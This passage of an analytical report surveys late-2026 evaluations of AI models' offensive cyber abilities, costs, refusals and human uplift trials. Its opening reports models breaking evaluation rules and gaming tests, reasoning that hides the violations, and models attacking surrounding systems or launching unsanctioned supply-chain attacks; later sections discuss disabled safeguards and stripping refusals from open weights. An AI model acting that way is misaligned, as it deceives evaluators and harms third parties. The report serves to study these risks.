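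All five models broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview. These figures include unsuccessful attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

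If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts to break the rules had succeeded undetected, they could have raised its score by as much as 14 percentage points. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published results to prevent this, and they know of no case in which they missed a false success. Reading transcripts slows testing and isn't always enough. AISI notes that rule-breaking significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

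Testers can't avoid much of this work by questioning the model. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's contained no sign of the violation in 40 percent of cases.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it broke the rules, and it thinks training methods explain much of the difference between models. OpenAI's results for Astra support this. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would try to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But good conduct in one test environment may not carry over to another. AISI later reported that in its own simulations, Astra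 carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Scores that are too low

Rule-breaking and contamination make models look better than they are, but weak test conditions do the opposite. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold both lower scores on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. Working with the testing company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

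A limit can also distort comparisons between models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over another model on ExploitBench shrank when OpenAI raised each model's turn limit from the standard 300 to 600.

A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. A legitimate success shows that a model can finish a range, but a model that fails might have finished with more tokens, a better scaffold or a few more weeks of training. State teams can afford the tokens and the scaffold, so even AISI's high scores may understate what those teams could do. A score from a simple setup may better reflect what a novice with an ordinary subscription could do.

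### What the ranges leave out

AISI concludes from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks on its own, once someone has given it access and told it to attack. The finding matters because many real organisations have networks like these, though it doesn't extend to better-protected ones.

The range is easier to attack than a real network. The model starts with a foothold, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The designers built in a route to full takeover, whereas an attacker on a real network can spend days looking for one that doesn't exist. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

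Even a small risk of detection at each step can make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model finishes a 32-step range 60 percent of the time when nobody is defending it. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the model at each step, it would finish only about 12 percent of the time. If the chance were 1 percent, it would finish about 43 percent of the time. A company where nobody reads the alerts would be close to the undefended case.

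Testers usually remove obstacles on the user's side too. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of US closed models to measure their full capability, so the scores don't reflect the refusals an ordinary customer would meet.

### Tests with defenders

In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that attacks by AI models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). That was before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and several newer tests can help check whether models have become stealthier.

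*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides eight open ranges with 156 internal machines in total, 113 of them decoys that are not on any route to the goal. Some ranges have antivirus software or honeypots, fake services meant to reveal intruders. In some, a simulated defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The paper also tests agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications.

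GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with a success rate of 31.7 percent on the internal networks and 16.1 percent on the web applications. When Liu and colleagues told agents where the weaknesses were and what kind to look for, its rates rose to 46.3 and 33.0 percent. These hints are a rough substitute for a knowledgeable human partner, so the improvement suggests that such a partner would still have helped a lot. The results aren't directly comparable with The Last Ones, partly because each attempt was stopped after two hours. Claude Opus 4.7's score also excludes 12 attempts that ended in refusals.

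The agents were still noisy, repeatedly triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs, although they could often recover when simple antivirus software blocked them. They also wasted many steps on machines that had no weakness to exploit. In the web tests, results varied a lot from run to run. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws, but only 17 of them more than once. A defender who scanned the applications only once would probably have missed many of these flaws.

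Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark of scenarios based on real incidents, with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security. The tests range from single tasks to full campaigns with several possible routes, and they record whether a model chooses sensible routes and recovers from its mistakes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't train on them. It acknowledges that simulated organisations can't fully reproduce real defences or human behaviour, and that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover agents working together.

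Only complete runs count towards the score. Epoch AI lists zero for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. Progress continued in the autumn, when Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported 59 percent for Astra and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten long scenarios. Models have become better at planning and completing whole operations. Measuring how much the simulated defences slow them down would require running the same scenarios with and without those defences.

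Irregular's shorter tests provide more direct evidence on stealth. Astra scored 100 percent both on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52 percent on evading defences, and Sol scored 51. The set has only 22 challenges, so the evasion result must be based on a small number of tasks. It still suggests that stealth, which earns no credit on AISI's ranges, was not improving as fast as the skills those ranges measure.

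### Tests on current products

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can reach a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared routes. This sometimes requires finding a flaw that nobody knew about. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy ones, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, while Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so experts' expectations seem to be an unreliable guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, the top category.

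Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI reached the more serious conclusion that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had done. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In Irregular's browser test, the sandbox was already off.

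The targets, the setup or the experts' involvement may explain why the two conclusions differ. If the experts' involvement is the reason, attackers without such help would probably get results closer to Irregular's.

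## What a run costs on closed and open-weight models

Many of the models' best scores come from runs with budgets that few users would choose. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on The Last Ones, and an attacker or security team would pay for the tokens used even if the attempt failed. A cheap model that needs several tries may cost less per success than an expensive one that succeeds at once, or much more.

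### From tokens to the price of a result

An agent reads far more text than it writes. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the record of the job at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each one adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The record ends at 100,000 tokens, but by then the model has read 2.55 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens read, that costs $20.40, not counting what the model writes.

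Prompt caching is a discount that many providers give on text the model has recently processed. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the same job costs $2.76. Users can therefore pay very different amounts for the same work on the same model, depending on how their scaffold and provider handle repeated text.

Some jobs also need paid tools, such as databases that record who has owned a web domain. Tokens and tool fees together make up the price of a run, but since runs can fail, the cost per success is more useful to a buyer:

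cost per success = average cost of an attempt ÷ success rate

The average cost per success includes failed attempts. If one model costs $10 per attempt and works half the time, a success costs $20 on average. A model that costs $2 per attempt but works only one time in 20 averages $40 per success, twice as much, even though each attempt costs a fifth of the price.

The formula assumes that failures are random, so another attempt may succeed. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also has a 50 percent success rate, but retrying the unsolved tasks only wastes money.

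### Attack and defence on one cost scale

Most cyber benchmarks report how often a model succeeds but include little about price. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) measured success rate and price for attack and defence, using the same agent software throughout.

To test attack, the researchers used a version of Cybench with 39 capture-the-flag challenges. Each agent had a command line and Python, and could submit up to three answers per attempt. The researchers ran every challenge three times, for a total of 117 attempts for most models. They stopped an attempt once its token cost passed a cap, usually $2.10, and counted it as a failure. They didn't tell the agents about the cap.

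The defence test used 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public competition from Splunk, which makes log-search software. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intruders. The questions concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Agents could search the logs for free and make a few paid enquiries per question, which cost half a cent for a web search and $1.29 for a domain's full ownership history. The questions were worth 10,300 points in total, and after each wrong answer the agent received a hint that reduced the points still available.

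GPT-5.5 had the study's headline result for attack, solving 94.1 percent of the challenges at a reported $1.16 per solve. The researchers calculated that cost by dividing a total of $42.47 by 36.7, the average number of challenges solved in one repetition. The paper doesn't specify whether the total covers one repetition or all three, but it must cover all three. Each attempt was capped at $2.10, so one repetition of 39 attempts could cost at most about $82, and the total for Claude Opus 4.8 is $94.58. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of its 117 attempts, so each success cost about $0.39, and the published $1.16 is closer to the cost of solving a challenge three times. This hardly affects the ranking, because the same correction applies to every model.

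| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Attempts declined | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
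| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $3.78 | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | none | none |

The three DeepSeek rows are for open-weight models, and the rest are for closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash has low token prices, but it averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, so each of its successes cost slightly more than GPT-5.5's at the same cap. It still did better than Opus 4.8, at less than half the cost per success. For short challenges like these, a buyer has no reason to assume that either kind of model will be the better value.

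### What a bigger budget buys

DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of the challenges with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a cap of $2.10. The researchers calculated the lower figure from the same attempts by counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures, so differences in luck between runs can't explain the gain.

Raising the cap produced 12 more successes and added $18.45 to the total cost. That is about $1.54 per additional success, more than four times the average cost of the successes below $0.80. An attacker with many possible targets might do better to give up early and move on, but a penetration tester who has to examine one particular system would have a reason to pay the higher price.

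In a June run, Opus 4.8's score rose from 55.6 to 74.4 percent when its attempts could cost more than $0.80. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 percentage points, because it had already solved most challenges for less. A low spending cap would therefore have made Opus 4.8 look much weaker relative to GPT-5.5 than it was.

On the defensive questions, doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, well within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 93.9 percent of the points for $28.80 and 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash at the lower cap cost $43.50 and made 4,450 calls. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends less on budget than on choosing the right searches. They think extra money often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important clue.

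The comparison between models supports this conclusion better than the doubled cap does. DeepSeek V4 Flash's total cost was lower under the higher cap, at $39.29, so the extra budget went unused. A separate limit on the length of each attempt cut off 14 of its 93 attempts, which may also have lowered its score. But GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive questions from spending beyond $0.80, more than it gained on the offensive ones. A larger budget can therefore help a defensive agent, though paying for a better model seems to help more.

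Paid tools can also cost more than the model. One full ownership history costs $1.29, which is more than an average question cost with Opus 4.8, including its other tools. A security team that gives an agent access to paid databases would probably want to limit those purchases separately from the agent's token budget.

### Remembered answers and missing costs

Splunk published the competition data in 2017, so models may have seen the answers in training. To test this, Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions, without the logs or any other tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9 percent of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5 percent and Opus 4.8 50.0 percent. Some answers may be guessable, but guessing probably doesn't explain scores this high, because three other models earned less than 20 percent.

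Memorized answers could also make a model look cheap to run, since an agent that already knows an answer needs few searches to confirm it. In the full test, agents received the answers to earlier questions when a later one depended on them. With those answers but no tools, Opus 4.8 earned 74.8 percent, so access to the logs added only about 19 points. Claude Fable 5 earned 19.9 percent without tools and 88.4 percent with them, using just 309 tool calls. Fable's result is therefore better evidence that a model can investigate efficiently, even though Opus 4.8 scored higher.

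Cybench is public too, and the researchers ran no similar memory test on it. Their cost figures also exclude analysts' time, servers, storage and the Splunk software. In a real investigation, half an hour of an analyst's time to check an answer could easily cost more than the tokens the agent used to produce it.

### Refusals and ordinary accounts

Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it declined all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 106 and solved the other 11. GPT-5.5's seven failures were also all refusals, and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only one of the attempts it didn't decline. For these models, the success rate mostly reflects how often the safeguards allowed the work. It measures what someone with an ordinary account could use, and is very weak evidence of the model's skill.

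Refusals also make cost per success misleading unless the success rate appears beside it. They use hardly any tokens, and Fable 5's 117 refusals cost $1.64 in total. Sol has the lowest cost per solve in the table because its many failures were almost free and the few challenges it attempted may have been easy. A user who needed one of the other challenges solved could not have got a solution from Sol by spending more.

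About two weeks after Sol's first run, the researchers tested it again on an account that had passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity verification. Its score rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent, and Terra's rose from 65.8 to 85.5 percent. The researchers don't claim that verification caused this, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the runs. Their caution is justified, because Luna, the third GPT-5.6 model, fell from 79.5 to 72.6 percent on Cybench, and all three models did worse on the defensive questions, which verification alone shouldn't cause. Still, a change as large as Sol's is hard to explain unless it refused less often.

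The safeguards interfered much less with defence. Fable 5 declined at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts on the defensive questions, and none of the GPT-5.6 models declined any. An analyst asking about logs may therefore get good service from a model that is useless to a penetration tester on the same kind of account. But the logs in Hugging Face's real investigation triggered refusals, so the competition data may understate the problem for incident responders. Each attempt also ended at the first detected refusal, so the results do not show how a customer who explained their purpose would have fared.

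### How far open-weight models trail

The open-weight models in the Cybench table did not refuse any tasks, so an ordinary user could get their full capability. But they trail the best closed models in skill. AISI estimated in July 2026 that this lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The 4-to-7-month range comes from two types of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest cyber models even when it was new.

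AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark has a stake in this claim because Anthropic sells closed models, but the larger gap on long tasks is consistent with it.

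AISI's estimate may also slightly underrate open-weight models, because AISI didn't tune its setup for them. And the lag depends on how quickly closed models improve. None of the open-weight models in the July comparison had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, whose release in April brought one of the largest jumps AISI had measured.

### What AISI paid

A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus cost only 85 cents per million tokens, probably because most of the text was repeated and qualified for a discount.

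Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and GLM-5.2 an average of 11, so each step cost about $5.30 with Opus and $4.20 with GLM. GLM's run cost 46 percent less, but only about 21 percent less per step. Even the per-step figure overstates GLM's savings if the later steps are harder. None of the four models completed the network in AISI's tests, so their cost per completed attack is unknown.

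AISI compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker or defender with thousands of such tasks would save a great deal by using the open-weight models. But the comparison leaves out every task that the cheaper model didn't solve reliably, where it would need retries or fail altogether.

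DeepSeek V4 Pro was the cheapest model in AISI's comparison but had the highest cost per solve in the study by Kassianik and colleagues, partly because it solved fewer than half the Cybench challenges. The two teams also calculated prices differently. AISI used the rates DeepSeek advertised in July, although it ran the model elsewhere. Kassianik and colleagues ran it in May through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosts, and used the average price of three of them. They found that the discount for repeated text didn't always apply, and their total may include some attempts restarted after errors. A published token price is therefore a poor guide to what a particular buyer will pay, especially for a model that many companies host.

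### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, but AISI left it out of that month's comparison because its weights were not yet public. Kassianik and colleagues found that K3 scored 86.3 percent on Cybench, about level with the verified version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.1 percent on the defensive questions. On short tasks, K3 was close to the best closed models that an ordinary customer could use.

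Kimi K3 did less well on long tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. K3 made some progress on the current products in FrontierCyber but solved nothing. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of cybersecurity knowledge.

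K3.1 Pro followed in October, and Moonshot published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. So few attempts can't show which model is better, but they suggest that a model anyone can download has reached roughly the level of one that Anthropic gave only to approved users five months earlier. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed about the same while both kinds of model have improved.

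According to Martin, each successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and failed runs cost the same, each success on the small network cost about $140 in total. Defenders on a real network might reduce the success rate to 1 percent, which would raise the model cost per success to $4,200. Many criminals could hope to gain more than that from a successful attack, so the price of running a model is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an attacker who can tolerate failure.

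K3.1 Pro, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed to complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without a route that the designers had planted. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

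In July, an $85 run of Opus 4.6 typically stalled halfway through a network. By December, a full takeover of a much harder network cost about $50 in the best case. On Zero Energy, a closed model is also better value for anyone who can get it without safeguards, because K3.1 Pro runs are cheap but none has succeeded yet.

### Hosting a model without a provider

A defender who runs an open-weight model privately can keep logs, source code and passwords away from outside companies. The model's developer can't change it, retire it or cut off access, so a team can build its routine around one version. Users of closed models don't have that assurance, as the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed. Martin also reports that Anthropic said on 8 December it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption.

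Hosting the strongest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the whole model has to stay in memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, that takes 1.4 terabytes, more than a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors can hold. If each processor rented for $3 an hour, two such servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A five-hour investigation that had the servers to itself would cost $240, several times AISI's estimate for a run on Astra. A large team that kept 20 five-hour investigations running at once would pay $12 for each.

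Private hosting suits organisations with steady work or unusually sensitive data, but it needs someone who can install and maintain the software that runs the model. A small company could use a smaller model, or rent a large one from a hosting service. Renting is cheaper for occasional work, but it means sending data to the host, and the service can fail. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, timeouts and other faults at the hosts spoiled 6 of 117 attempts with the open-weight model MiniMax M3.

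Open weights can also come with licence terms. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that K3's licence lets companies use and modify the model internally without extra conditions, so a company that checks its own code is unaffected. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and larger products must display its branding. Criminals can ignore these terms, but a security firm that builds K3 into a service for clients has to check whether they apply.

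Attackers gain the same independence from providers and can also remove a model's safeguards. AISI notes that training a model to decline harmful requests is often easy to undo once someone has the weights. But attackers need hardware and technical skill too, which favours organised groups over novices.

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

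A developer can still limit a model before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro nevertheless matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges and didn't refuse any of the tasks. The ranges may not test exploit writing much, since an intruder can often get through a company network with stolen passwords and known flaws. The reduction may also have weakened K3.1 Pro, but only a comparison with the unreduced model could show this.

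## Experiments with novices and technical users

The price of running a model rarely stops an attacker now, but a lack of skill still might. A novice with a capable model has to know how to set it up, what to ask for and whether to believe the answer. Researchers study this by measuring human uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

### Why uplift needs a control group

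To measure how much AI helps people hack, researchers need a control group of similar people who attempt the same task without it. Suppose 40 of 100 novices break into a practice machine with a chatbot's help. Some of them might have succeeded with just a search engine. If 25 of 100 people in the control group succeed, the uplift from the chatbot is 15 percentage points. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early hacking experiment of this kind, which gave people either ChatGPT or search engines in June 2023.

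The researchers also have to assign the AI at random, because people who choose to use it differ from people who don't. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest had AI agents, and that the strongest players were the ones who brought them. Comparing teams with and without agents would therefore credit the AI with some of the players' own skill. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in another contest, NeuroGrid, 73 percent of 120 AI-agent teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of 958 human-only teams. This comparison has the same problem, since a team that takes the trouble to connect an agent to the contest platform is probably not a casual entrant.

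Testing a model alone leaves out the user, who has to choose what to ask, carry out the advice, notice mistakes and keep going after a failure. This omission can matter a lot. In biology, models scored highly on benchmarks in 2025, but in the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 percent of novices with AI completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

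### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to run a similar trial for hacking, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not. RAND recruited novices and people with technical backgrounds, some of whom had studied or worked in cybersecurity.

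AI had little clear effect on whether people finished a whole chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical users, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

An uplift of 18 points can fail to be statistically significant when the groups are small. Suppose 100 of the 157 participants were novices, split equally, and 24 of the 50 with AI finished, compared with 15 of the 50 without. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies, would run from about −1 to 37 points. These results would be compatible with AI making no difference, and also with AI more than doubling the share of novices who finish. RAND would have needed about 110 novices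 in each group, or 220 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at these completion rates.

The difference between the two kinds of user is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty in both estimates. If the other 57 participants were technical users and about half of them finished without AI, the interval for the 13-point difference would run from roughly −19 to 45 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices more than others, and Aguirre and colleagues describe it the same way.

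When almost nobody in either group finishes the harder chains, researchers can tell that success is rare but can't learn much about uplift. Even if none of 50 novices finished, the true success rate could be as high as about 6 percent, which might be enough for a criminal group with many recruits and targets.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical users 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because AI may change who finishes. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the 2.2 figure would understate the benefit to a typical novice.

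### Help in getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift and distinguish it from execution uplift, which applies to every step. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each step in a four-step chain, and so a 6 percent chance of finishing it. If AI raises the chance to 80 percent at the first step only, the novice finishes 10 percent of the time. If AI raises it to 80 percent at every step, the novice finishes 41 percent of the time.

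In the risk model by Murray and colleagues, onboarding uplift would mostly increase the number of people who attempt attacks, while execution uplift would also make each attempt more likely to succeed. RAND's recommendations fit this reading, since RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and warns companies to expect more persistent ones. But Aguirre and colleagues can't tell how much of the early benefit came from skills the AI taught rather than motivation to continue. Study volunteers may need more encouragement than attackers who hope to make money, so the motivational part may matter less outside the trial.

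Another experiment found a clearer benefit for less experienced people, on a narrower task. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out how two programs functioned without seeing the source code. Each participant had AI for only one of the programs, with the program and the order chosen at random. Novices gained understanding almost twice as fast with AI (p = 0.03), and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the experts. Experts gained little from AI. The AI models dated from 2024, and the novices reported an average of two years' experience, so they were not complete beginners. Participants also had to explain only how someone could break in, which leaves out much of the work in RAND's chains.

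Refusals reduced the benefit in RAND's trial. Half the participants with AI had at least one request declined, and 40 percent of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the models with ordinary safeguards on.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

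| | Trial with people | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on the challenges | 157 novices and technical users, half with AI | An agent, with light supervision by researchers |
| AI | Models from 2025, used as chatbots | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |

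All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

The models and the way of using them changed at the same time, so the retest can't show how much each contributed. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They studied 41 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. The participants had a chat assistant based on Claude models, and the researchers also tested autonomous agents that used the same models on the same challenges.

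The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough to have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in model fees. With Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, the same agent scored 4,300 points and would have come fifth. Evidently, 2025 models could do more than most people got out of them through a chat window. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since the same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

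This comparison does not measure uplift, since no group of participants worked without AI. It also somewhat favors the agents, because they had up to three attempts at each challenge and the second-place score came from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model.

The chat logs help explain why people got less from the same models. Many participants pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. Participants with little experience using AI for security succeeded in 27 percent of their tasks, compared with 62 percent for experienced AI users. The less experienced group's logs also contained 91 percent of the refusals and other safeguard errors. Even skilled participants often ran a suggested command and pasted back the result, typically within 23 seconds. This involved little more than passing messages between the AI and the computer, which an agent does itself.

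An agent also lets a user make up for some missing skill by spending more on tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on its ranges by up to 59 percent and required no technical sophistication from the operator. To get ten times as much work from a chatbot, a user would have to read and act on ten times as many replies.

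### What the retest implies about novices

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They recruited no new participants, so they inferred this from what the agent did for researchers. The inference assumes that novices would install the tool, write prompts as good as the researchers' and know when to step in.

The inference is strong for passive targets, which don't respond to an attack. The prompts needed no expertise, and a chatbot can explain how to install an agent. Finding the hidden string also confirms that the attack has worked, so a novice wouldn't have to judge the result. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a novice breached 14 real companies, though we can't tell from one success how many other novices tried and failed.

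There are still reasons to treat these results with caution. RAND's researchers knew every challenge had a solution, which makes it easier to restart a stalled agent instead of giving up. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that another model had left on the target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low. And a novice using a closed model today might face more refusals, as Claude Fable 5's results on Cybench suggest.

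A small trial could settle most of this for the harder chains, because almost nobody finished them before. If 10 of 20 novices with an agent finished and none of 20 without AI did, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

Sperisen and colleagues extend their conclusion to real systems with known, unpatched flaws. They think novices can already exploit many of these, or will be able to very soon. This is reasonable for neglected systems, which can be nearly as passive as a test machine. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was advising organisations in December to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

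The inference is much weaker for defended systems. Nobody was trying to detect the agent in the retest. A novice also may not recognise the signs that a security team has noticed the attack, or know how to respond. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

### Skilled users with agents

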